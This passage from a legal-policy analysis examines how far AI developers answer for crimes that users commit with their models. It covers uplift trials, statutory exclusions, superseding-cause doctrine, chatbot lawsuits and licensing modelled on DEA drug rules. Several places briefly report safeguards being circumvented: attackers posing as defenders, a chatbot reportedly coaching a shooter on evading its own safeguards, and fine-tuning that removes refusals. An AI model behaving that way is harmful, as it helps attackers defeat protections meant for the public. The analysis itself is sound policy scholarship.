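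Yet the experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. Good instructions are evidence of the information the model can supply, but uplift depends on how much worse the plan would have been without the model. An investigator who finds an alarming answer in a thief's chat history therefore has no evidence of uplift from that answer alone.

The newest system card from Anthropic relies more on expert judgment. Specialists rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them develop catastrophic scenarios, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, indicating that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Because experts can disagree this much, whether a model met a threshold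 of 3 would depend heavily on whom the developer hired.

The card also describes an exercise in which five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without one, so the exercise did not measure uplift.

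Cybersecurity has fewer trials with human participants, and there seems to be no large controlled trial of AI help for attackers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small study of novices learning in hacking competitions, reports signs that an AI agent made it easier to get started and sped up progress. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) has a stronger design, with a target of 60 freelance developers who work both with and without AI, but they repair flaws rather than exploit them.

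Developers mostly test what the model can do alone. Axios reported that OpenAI's scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model at the Critical level. Trials with human users become less important at this level. If a model can carry out an attack from one instruction, any user who can get past its safeguards has roughly the same chance of success as the model. The least skilled users then gain the most, because they were the least likely to succeed without it.

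### Publicly available to whom, and in what form?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act all exclude harm or risk from information that people could have got elsewhere. These exclusions are the closest thing in the texts to a legal baseline for uplift, but they differ in three ways.

| Text | Available to whom? | In what form? | Does information from other AI models count as available? |
|---|---|---|---|
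| SB 1047 | An "ordinary person", reasonably | Not specified | Yes, from models too small for the bill to cover |
| SB 53 | Not specified | Substantially similar | Not from a foundation model |
| FRONTIER Act, exclusion | Not specified | Substantially similar | Not from a foundation model |
| FRONTIER Act, weapons clause | The public | Not specified | Not specified |

The "ordinary person" in SB 1047 caused a sharp dispute in 2024. Some critics feared that courts would assume this person knows very little. In tort cases, the ordinary person knows that ice makes roads slippery but probably can't read a virology paper. A developer might then be liable because its model had explained public science too clearly. The critics argued that nobody would sue a brilliant teacher who posts biology videos if one viewer out of millions later built a weapon.

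Defenders of the bill replied that the exclusion referred to what an ordinary person could access, not to what that person already knew. Because ordinary people could already consult smaller AI models that the bill did not cover, they argued, nearly all existing knowledge was accessible to them. They also rejected the comparison with a teacher because they saw a chatbot as more like a private tutor, and the police would certainly want to question a tutor who had spent weeks coaching the person who built the weapon.

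The defenders were probably right about the wording, but "accessible" is ambiguous, because anyone can download a technical paper but few people can use it. If finding the paper is enough, the exclusion covers almost everything a model says about published science. If the person must also be able to understand the paper, a model that explains the jargon has provided something new. Even then, the developer would be liable only if the model materially enabled the harm. The model arguably did not if the plotter could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous chemist to explain the paper.

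SB 53 dropped the reference to an ordinary person and added "in a substantially similar form". This seems better, because much of what a model contributes is the form it gives to information. Gupta and colleagues think the danger is that a model might help a non-expert turn scattered information into a coherent plan. Suppose the thief's model gathers facts from 40 manuals, puts them in order and adapts them to the hospital's network. Each fact is public, but no public source contains the plan. A developer could still argue that the plan is similar enough in form to the manuals, and a court that agreed would exclude much of what the uplift trials measure. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, both groups could read the same public web pages, but the AI group still tended to get further.

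The new wording doesn't specify who must have access. A manual in one university library is public in some sense, and a stolen document on a criminal forum may be too. A regulator could reasonably consider what this attacker or a similar one could have found with ordinary effort.

Whether another AI system's output counts as a public source depends on whether the system is a "foundation model". The FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialized biology program might not qualify, so a developer could perhaps cite that program's output as a public source, even though it could not cite a rival's chatbot.

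The bill's weapons clause has no such exception for other models, so a rival's chatbot might make assistance "publicly available" under that clause. The best argument against this reading is that it would give the words "other than a foundation model" in the exclusion almost no effect, since the exclusion matters chiefly for weapons. Courts usually avoid readings that make some of a statute's words pointless. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, doesn't help because it describes the exclusion simply as covering publicly accessible information, without mentioning foundation models.

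### From a group of volunteers to one attacker

A trial measures a model's average effect on a group, which can conceal large differences between people, while a license review may begin with one person and one attack. Suppose a model raises a group's success rate from 10% to 20%. It might have doubled everyone's chances, or it might have raised half the group from 10% to 30% and done nothing for the other half. The probability that the model caused a randomly chosen success is 50% either way, but in the second case it is 67% for someone in the half that benefited and zero for everyone else. An investigator who relied on the trial alone could not tell which half the attacker belonged to.

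A null result doesn't settle an individual case either. Four people with AI models completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, but we can't tell from the totals whether any of them needed the models. The pooled estimate of 1.42 implies a probability of causation of about 30% for a typical task, but the top of the plausible range implies about 62%, and the bottom implies no positive effect. That range is too wide to support a finding either way.

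The inference is much stronger when almost nobody succeeds without the model. If none of 100 people in a control group manages a task, investigators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If 20% of people with the model succeed, even a 3% baseline gives a probability of causation of 85%. Investigators then need to know much less about the individual attacker, because few people could have succeeded alone.

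Even so, the trial has to resemble the attack. The participants' skills should be close to the attacker's, and their task to the step in which he used the model. Trials often differ from real attacks in such respects. Hong and colleagues barred participants from asking anyone for help or studying at home, and supplied them with a laboratory. A real attacker can ask for help and study at home, but must arrange his own laboratory. The participants were also paid for their time, and may have been less persistent than someone with a grudge or a ransom to collect.

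The version of the model tested also matters. Researchers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at worst, so a thief who used the developer's ordinary chatbot might have got much less help than the volunteers did. The thief in the hospital case used the freelancer's derivative model, so a trial without safeguards would suit his case better.

An investigator also cannot safely multiply the results of separate tasks, because the steps of an attack are rarely independent and a step the model cannot help with may stop nearly everyone. If an attack had five independent steps and a model made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with wide uncertainty.

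A trial can give investigators a starting probability for one event, which they then adjust for the particular attacker. It can support a conclusion by itself only if the effect is very large and the attacker closely resembles the participants. The trial's average result is much more useful for predicting what the next thousand users will do, because that prediction is also about a group. The same trial may therefore justify a new safeguard even though it cannot show that the model caused the attack that led to the review.

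### When the baseline moves

The most troubling objection to material uplift is that it shrinks as other models improve. Suppose 2% of plotters would succeed without AI, and developers then release 16 models in turn, each raising the best available success rate by half a percentage point. By the end, 10% of plotters succeed. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, although together they have made attacks five times as likely to succeed. An open-weight release affects this calculation for especially long, because nobody can reliably withdraw the copies and every later model has to be compared with them.

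Developers already have reasons to think this way. AINews reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its own safety requirements if rivals release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic no longer commits to bringing its models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. It explains in its policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. A company can reasonably worry about this, but a regulator with authority over all developers is better placed to avoid the problem.

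One response is to fix the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. The sixteenth model in the example would then count as a fivefold increase, no matter how many rivals had reached nearly the same level. But the weakest model on the market would also show large uplift over 2021, even though removing it would protect nobody. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on participants' devices and across the network, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. A trial in 2030 would have to find participants who could work as people did in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

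Others accept that uplift shrinks, and argue that a small figure is correct if the attacker could do as well with another model. This argument, which is the substitution problem again, is sound for a decision about one model, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rise from 2% to 10%.

Reporting both figures avoids most of the difficulty. Anthropic promises in its policy to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. When a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such reporting as a way for the company to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high. The signal has limited force if the company goes ahead anyway, but a regulator could act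 on the same two figures. In the example, suspending the sixteenth model would lower plotters' success rate by at most half a percentage point, while an effective safeguard on all 16 could lower it by up to eight.

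## Does a malicious user's choice relieve the developer?

Even if the evidence shows that the thief could not have locked the hospital's records without the model, the developer can still argue that the thief chose to do it. That argument is about scope of responsibility rather than cause in fact. Courts have long heard it in cases about railways, drug companies and gun makers, and they accept it less readily than they once did.

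### When a crime cuts off responsibility

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a derailed tank car had spilled gasoline through a Louisville neighborhood, and a man named Duerr ignited it by striking a match. He said he had been lighting a cigar, but other testimony suggested he meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr was careless, but not if he acted maliciously, because the railway had no duty to anticipate a crime.

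Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a deliberate crime is normally a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier careless party of liability even if the carelessness gave the criminal his opportunity. The rule does not apply if the careless party realized, or should have realized, that it might create such an opportunity and that someone might take it. Section 449 adds that if the likelihood of a particular act is one of the hazards that make conduct careless, that act does not relieve the careless party, even if it is a crime. For example, a burglary does not relieve a guard who left a warehouse unlocked, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving it unlocked careless.

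In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train in Virginia carried a young woman past her station, and she had to walk back through an area with a bad reputation, where two men raped her. The state's highest court held that a railway could be liable for such crimes, because the danger of an attack was what made it careless to leave her there.

Under section 34 of the Restatement (Third), when an independent act, whether a crime or an accident, is also a cause of the harm, the careless party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. If a developer carelessly releases a model that readily writes attack code, the thief's crime is the risk that made the release careless, so the developer can't use his choice as a defense. If the developer was careless only in letting the model give wrong drug doses, it isn't liable for the attack, even though the model helped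 to cause it. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to license conditions and not accept misuse as an excuse from a developer that broke a condition meant to prevent it.

A malicious user may deserve a long prison sentence, but that does not show that the developer took reasonable care. Some misuse of any popular product is foreseeable, and that alone does not make its maker careless. Nobody holds kitchen knife makers responsible for stabbings, for example, because no reasonable precaution would let them sell only to people who will not misuse the knives. A developer that runs its own model can reasonably take more precautions, because it can refuse one request and answer the next.

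### The clause New York passed and then dropped

New York's legislature wrote a rule on this point for frontier models. In the version passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, provided that a harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" did not result from a developer's activities unless all three of these conditions held:

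1. The developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm".
2. The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
3. A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

An earlier New York State Senate text of the bill had a much looser rule. It required only that the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. That rule is close to a material-uplift test and includes nothing about foreseeability or safeguards.

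The words "probable consequence" could have relieved developers of responsibility for almost all misuse by their users. Suppose one user in ten million commits a serious attack with a model's help. A developer with 300 million users can expect about 30 such attacks, so some attack is nearly certain, but an attack by any particular user is extremely unlikely. The clause refers to the conduct of "the" intervening actor, which favors the developer because it can be read as meaning one particular user. A regulator would do better to consider the type of conduct, because a developer chooses its safeguards for all its users.

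The preventability condition raises the substitution problem again. If better safeguards would have led the thief to switch to a rival's model within the hour, they would have prevented his use of this model but not his attack. That short delay might count as having "mitigated" the harm, but it seems a weak basis for holding the developer responsible.

The condition could also have kept the government from hearing about the worst cases. Suppose a plotter builds a chemical weapon with a model's help, using a previously unknown way around its safeguards that nobody yet knows how to block, and 120 people die. The developer could not reasonably have prevented this, so under the clause the deaths did not result from its activities and were not a "critical harm". The developer might still have had to report the incident, because the act also required reports of unauthorized use or a critical failure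 of controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But it would be strange for a developer to have to argue about preventability before deciding whether to report 120 deaths. The condition makes much more sense as a limit on penalties than as a limit on reporting.

The New York State Assembly's amending bill (2026) drops the clause by repealing the whole article and replacing it with one that has no such clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27 as Senate Bill S 8828, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. As in the 2025 version, a sentence in the Assembly text allows a developer to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, but that sentence provides no standard for judging the claim.

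### Should the law shield developers from misuse?

A week before Hochul signed, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which advises against letting states hold developers responsible when other people use their models to break the law. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, explains that the framework calls for a single national standard on the grounds that conflicting state laws would hurt American competitiveness. She also notes a well-established principle that companies are not responsible for what other people do with lawfully marketed products. Developers can also argue that they cannot know the purpose of most requests, since a security tester and a thief may type the same words.

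By contrast, a Senate bill called the AI LEAD Act covers products that are unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", according to the copy on congress.wiki.

Ramakrishnan takes a position between these two. He defends negligence liability, under which a developer pays only if it was careless, against strict liability, under which it pays regardless. His main reason is that negligence better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. A developer that paid for every crime committed with its model, but collected only a small part of the model's value to society, might withhold a model that did far more good than harm. The same reasoning counts against a complete shield, which would protect a developer even when it skipped a cheap precaution that would have prevented a serious crime.

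Ramakrishnan also concedes a good deal to critics of liability. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover those risks. He concludes that the government, or neutral outside experts with real powers, must check developers' work in advance.

Tran is concerned about how far a shield against liability for users' conduct would extend. The framework would let states keep enforcing their consumer and child protection laws, so they could still require safe design. But a chatbot's output depends on both its design and what the user types. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols, and an operator without them breaks the law whatever its users do. A broader duty, such as adapting safeguards as patterns of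 use change, would be easier to challenge as disguised liability for users' conduct. Tran expects states to respond by writing narrower mandates.

She may overstate how much courts have settled. She writes that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after months of chatbot conversations, resolved the matter "cleanly as a design defect", but the ruling was on motions to dismiss and decided only that the case could continue.

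The recommendation is addressed to Congress and concerns liability under state law. A federal regulator that suspends a license doesn't hold the developer liable to anyone, so Congress could enact both the shield and a licensing system. The argument for a shield is also weaker when applied to licensing. It may be unfair to make a company pay for a stranger's crime, but a new safeguard can protect other hospitals whether or not the company was at fault.

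### What the Supreme Court has said about suppliers

Developers will probably cite two recent Supreme Court decisions, both unanimous. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism, alleging that the companies knew the group recruited on their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It found that the companies had treated the terrorists like any other users and that the family had shown no close connection between the platforms and this attack.

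In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government accused American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, with an exception for those that knowingly break the law on gun sales. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the makers had aided the dealers' crimes. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and failing to supervise dealers more strictly was not enough. The Court did not decide whether the makers' conduct was the proximate cause of the violence.

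A developer that offers its model to everyone on the same terms and knows nothing about the thief is therefore very unlikely to have aided and abetted him. In *Taamneh*, the Court left open the possibility of liability in other cases, such as when a supplier's goods are so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would itself be assistance. The Court cited *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company mailed a doctor far more morphine than an honest practice could use. A victim could also argue that a model that writes attack code on request is less passive than a website that hosts a recruitment video, but no court has settled whether the model's activity counts as the company's participation.

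The two decisions concern people who join in a wrong, and neither establishes when a supplier is negligent. A regulator would misread them by citing them as proof that a developer's safeguards were acceptable.

### The suits over chatbots

By the start of September 2026, victims and families had filed more than 30 suits, most of them about OpenAI's ChatGPT, against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*). Ayanian describes three of them in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, and Zane Shamblin, aged 23, allege that ChatGPT contributed to their sons' suicides, and a third suit alleges that it encouraged a man to kill his mother and himself. Ayanian expects causation to decide the negligence claims.

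These claims differ from the hospital case because the families say the conversations helped produce the choice. Section 34 concerns an "independent" act, and a decision that a chatbot encouraged for months is arguably not independent of the chatbot. The thief, by contrast, had decided to rob someone before he used the model.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation.

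OpenAI had some warning about the user in the Tumbler Ridge case. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in that small British Columbia town killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a school, and then herself. Bond recounts that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, according to one complaint for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered alerting the police but did not. She opened a second account, which the company says it did not discover until after the shooting.

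The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged her a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations department overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The first seven suits in California, listed by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Edelson PC (2026), claim negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition. Thirty more suits followed in September.

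OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the California suits so that the victims would have to sue in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the case involves local "law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". OpenAI makes this point about where to hold the trial, but it could easily become an argument about causation, namely that many others had a chance to stop the shooter. That would not by itself clear OpenAI, because a harm can have several causes.

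An investigator would have to separate three things that OpenAI did or failed to do. The first is what ChatGPT told her. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a Mother Jones report that the chatbot advised her on getting around its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the conversations released, so they should soon be public. They may show how much practical help she received, which could be little. The second is the ban, which she evaded with another account. The third is the company's silence toward the police, which raises the hardest but-for question because nobody knows what officers would have done in June 2025 or whether it would still have mattered the following February.

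The law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The best-known exception in California is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The state's highest court held that a therapist who learns of such a threat must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not a therapist and has never met its users, but it can read what they write and employs people to assess threats. If a court extended the duty to OpenAI, the shooter's choice would be no defense under section 449, because the duty would exist only because of the danger that she would shoot someone. The serious disputes would be about whether OpenAI has this duty and whether a warning would have worked.

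### How drug distributors lose their registration

Federal drug law has dealt with a very similar chain of events for decades. A wholesaler ships oxycodone to a pharmacy, the pharmacy sells it to people with no medical need, and one of them dies. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) does not have to prove that any particular shipment caused a death before it bars the wholesaler from distributing opioids.

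Every distributor of controlled drugs must register with the DEA. Section 824 of title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the agency suspend or revoke a registration on several grounds, including a false application, a drug felony and acts inconsistent with the public interest. None of these requires proof that somebody was hurt. The D.C. Circuit's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) sets out what the agency considers under the public-interest ground:

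- whether the distributor has maintained effective controls against diversion, the movement of drugs out of legitimate channels;
- whether it has complied with state and local law;
- whether it has convictions for drug offenses;
- its past experience with controlled drugs;
- anything else relevant to public health and safety.

The agency can weigh these factors as it thinks appropriate and need not make findings on all of them.

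Effective controls include a system for spotting suspicious orders, such as ones of unusual size, frequency or pattern. A distributor must report each suspicious order to the DEA. It may then ship the order only if it investigates and concludes that the drugs are unlikely to be diverted.

Masters Pharmaceutical sold drugs in bulk to pharmacies across the country. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. Masters settled the following year, paid $500,000 and promised a better system. Its new computer program compared each pharmacy's orders with the previous six months and held any that looked abnormal. Employees then had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently and examine a report of everything the pharmacy had dispensed.

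The program worked, but employees often ignored it. They deleted held orders or reduced them until they looked normal, then shipped the drugs without telling the DEA. One pharmacy explained that it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters recorded the homes' names. Employees shipped some orders "with reservation", which showed that they had doubts they didn't share with the agency.

The DEA began new proceedings in 2013. An administrative law judge, who required a report only when diversion was likely, found only one failure to report and thought it did not justify revocation. The agency's acting head held that a suspicion needs far less evidence than that, and he found hundreds of violations. Because the unreported orders were enough to justify revocation, he did not decide whether Masters had also been wrong to ship them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation.

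Several of the court's other rulings would matter to an AI developer. Masters had few records of the calls its employees were supposed to make, and the court let the DEA treat the missing records as evidence that nobody had called. A developer under a similar law could not benefit from keeping poor logs. The DEA could also use warnings from before the 2009 settlement to show what Masters knew about its customers, although it had agreed not to penalize the company for that period. Masters argued that DEA inspectors had reviewed its new system and raised no written objection. The court replied that the system was only a few days old at the time, and that approving a procedure on paper did not excuse a failure to follow it. Government testing of a model before release would presumably protect a developer no more than the DEA's review protected Masters.

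The agency can also act much faster. In February 2012, it immediately suspended the registration of a Florida distribution center in the same order that began the proceedings. The owner challenged the suspension in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012).

An important weakness of the system is that suspicious behavior is hard to define. Even after the government won the Masters case, distributors complained that the rules on suspicious orders were unclear, according to FDA Law Blog's *DEA Administrative Decisions*. A rule about suspicious conversations would be even harder to write, because a user who asks how ransomware works may be a student, a novelist or a thief, whereas a pharmacy that suddenly triples its oxycodone orders is clearly unusual.

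### Bypassed safeguards, ignored warnings and repeat abusers

A licensing law of this kind would hold the developer responsible for its own controls, and the user's crime would prompt someone to check them. The table compares how the rules would probably treat four situations.

| Situation | Aiding and abetting | Negligence | License ground: failed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user finds a new way around good safeguards | No | Probably not | Not yet |
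| The developer leaves a known bypass open for months | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| The system flags a user, but nobody reads the flags | Probably not | Depends on the duty | Yes |
| The developer learns of a specific plot and keeps helping | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

A bypassed safeguard alone is weak evidence against the developer, since determined people eventually get past most safeguards. In a 2025 espionage campaign, for example, attackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to do defensive security work. An investigator would want to know whether the developer had operated the controls it promised, when it learned of the weakness and how quickly it responded. If an attacker used a trick that had circulated on public forums for months, the developer would struggle to argue that its controls were effective.

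This approach has a gap when a developer runs every control properly but no existing control can make its model safe. The DEA's last factor, public health and safety, might cover such a case, but an AI statute should probably make this situation a separate ground for action, so that officials do not have to invent a failure of controls to act.

An ignored warning is strong evidence against a developer because it shows that the developer knew of the danger before it made its choice. But if warnings count against developers, developers have a reason not to look for them, which is the problem Ramakrishnan describes. Drug law reduces this problem by making monitoring compulsory, so a distributor that avoids suspicion by not examining its orders has broken the rule. A license could similarly require the developer to search for misuse, review what it finds within a fixed time and record its decision.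 A mistaken judgment with written reasons would then count much less against the developer than a flag that nobody read.

The DEA expected Masters to be more careful with pharmacies that had already lied to it. A developer that bans someone for planning violence should likewise try to recognize that person if they return, for instance by payment card or device, though it will sometimes fail. The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows that the ban did not work, but not that OpenAI could reasonably have detected the account.

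Reports to a regulator could help where no single company can see the whole pattern. The DEA collects reports of suspicious orders from the entire supply chain because a pharmacy that one distributor refuses may try another. A user banned by one AI developer can likewise switch to another. A regulator that received reports from every developer could notice when people moved between models, which would make it harder for a thief to replace a model he had been banned from using.

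Reporting would intrude on privacy much more than it does in drug law, where the reports concern pharmacies that have agreed to regulation. A developer with 300 million users that flagged one in 10,000 each year would file 30,000 reports a year. Even if 30 of those users were planning an attack, 99.9% of the reports would be about people who were not. A sensible compromise would be for developers to send the licensing regulator anonymous reports at a low threshold of suspicion, but to give names to the police only when the threat is much more serious. OpenAI said publicly in April that it notifies law enforcement of an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Under this compromise, the regulator would have received a report about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, but the police might still not have received the account holder's name.

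## Who answers for deployers, fine-tuned versions and open-weight copies?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see the requests that arrive through another company's product, close that company's account and change the model quickly. It can do less about a version that a customer has fine-tuned, and almost nothing about weights that other people have downloaded. A license review therefore has to depend more on what the developer did before release when it has less control afterward.

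The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, would turn this idea into an instruction to judges. In a common-law suit over harm from AI, a court should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control". A company has material control only if it has both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify the system in the specific situation that caused the harm. The draft attaches no presumption to either factor, so courts would decide how much each matters. A licensing regulator could still usefully start with the same two questions.

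### Deployers that change the product or ignore its instructions

The *AI LEAD Act*, a product-liability bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, is much more detailed. It makes the developer liable for a defective AI system. A deployer is liable as though it were the developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and the misuse proximately causes the harm. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, so the term would cover the thief in the hospital case as well as the software firm.

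A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate. Suppose the developer supplies a filter that blocks requests for attack code, and the software firm removes it from its programming assistant because users complain about false alarms. If the firm's contract with the developer allows the removal, it is not a substantial modification, because the developer authorized it. If the contract forbids it, the firm may be liable as a developer, though it could argue that the developer should have expected some customers to remove the filter anyway.

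Even then, the original developer can be liable. The bill exempts it from strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the modification. Read literally, that exemption would almost never apply, because removing a filter causes harm only if the underlying model will write attack code. The exemption also doesn't cover claims that the developer was careless.

Now suppose the firm keeps the filter but lets the assistant run commands on customers' servers, and the assistant deletes a clinic's appointment records. Under the bill, a use the developer intended is neither a modification nor a misuse. If the developer advertised its model for this kind of work, adding the tools doesn't make the firm liable as a developer. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court infers one from the developer's target market and how it distributed the model, so a developer gains little by being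 vague.

The developer's manual might also say that a person must approve every command, and the firm might turn approval off to save time. The firm has probably misused the product intentionally if it knew about the instruction, but probably not if it never read the manual. The court must dismiss a firm that didn't misuse the product intentionally if the firm asks and the developer is in court and can pay, unless turning off approval counts as a substantial modification. This oddly rewards a firm for not reading the manual. The firm might still face a claim under state law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict.

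If the developer is insolvent or no American court can reach it, the deployer may have to pay everything the developer would have owed. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, but will probably recover little. An American firm that builds its product on a foreign open-weight model would therefore take on most of the legal risk of that model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is closer to the law on car parts. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. Under the text adopted by Parliament and the Council of the EU, the maker of a defective component is liable if the component makes the whole product defective. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's maker. If the assistant was unsafe only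 because the firm let it run commands without approval, the developer would have a defense that the AI LEAD Act doesn't spell out.

A licensing regulator can normally act only through the developer, because the software firm has no license to lose. It could, for instance, require the developer to check that customers have kept a filter in place. It therefore needs to establish what the developer could see and what it did next, and does not need to divide the harm into shares. If the firm's account suddenly began sending thousands of requests for attack code each week, and the developer did nothing for two months, the incident is good evidence that the developer's controls failed. If the developer cut the firm off the next day, there is little reason to reopen the developer's license, even if the firm's customers had already done a lot of damage.

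### When does a fine-tuned version become someone else's model?

The freelancer in the hospital case fine-tuned the model until it stopped refusing to write attack code. Suppose the original model took 10²⁶ operations to train, while his fine-tuning took 10²⁰, one-millionth as many, and cost $200.

A cheap modification can greatly increase risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 plotters, with no rival models, 20 would succeed without AI, an average of 27.5 with a model whose safeguards worked, and 50 with a model that had none. On those figures, the freelancer's $200 modification nearly doubles the number of successful attacks. Of the 30 successes that depend on AI, 22.5 also depend on his removing the refusals. The developer could blame him for those, but they depend just as much on the model, since without it he would have had nothing to modify.

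Legislators and officials have proposed several tests for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The oldest is based on computing power. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model, and the fine-tuner as its developer, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer was meant to remain responsible for the fine-tuned version.

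The bill's wording didn't quite achieve this. Its definition of a fine-tuned derivative covers versions made with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, so a version fine-tuned for $200 seems to fall outside it. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, summarized the clause as requiring at least 3×10²⁵ operations, when that number is actually the maximum. The original developer might still have had to answer for harm caused by the $200 version, because the bill also covered harm that the developer had materially enabled by releasing the original model.

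Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU AI Act, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3×10²⁵, close to California's figure. For a model trained with 10²⁷, the European threshold is ten times higher, while California's stays the same. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computing power on a larger model.

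The guidelines describe the one-third rule as an indicative criterion. Under the principle behind it, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a powerful model plausibly changes its systemic risk a great deal, so the freelancer might count as a provider under that principle even though he misses the threshold by a factor of more than 300,000. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. Its *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the guidelines do not bind courts.

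These compute thresholds are reasonable for their original purpose. The Commission had to decide who must write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, and a hobbyist who adapts a model to write in Welsh should not have to do either. Computing power is also fairly easy to estimate before anything goes wrong. But it measures how much work the modifier did, which can have very little to do with how dangerous the modified model is.

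The Product Liability Directive looks at the danger directly. Where product-safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it makes the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new or different way.

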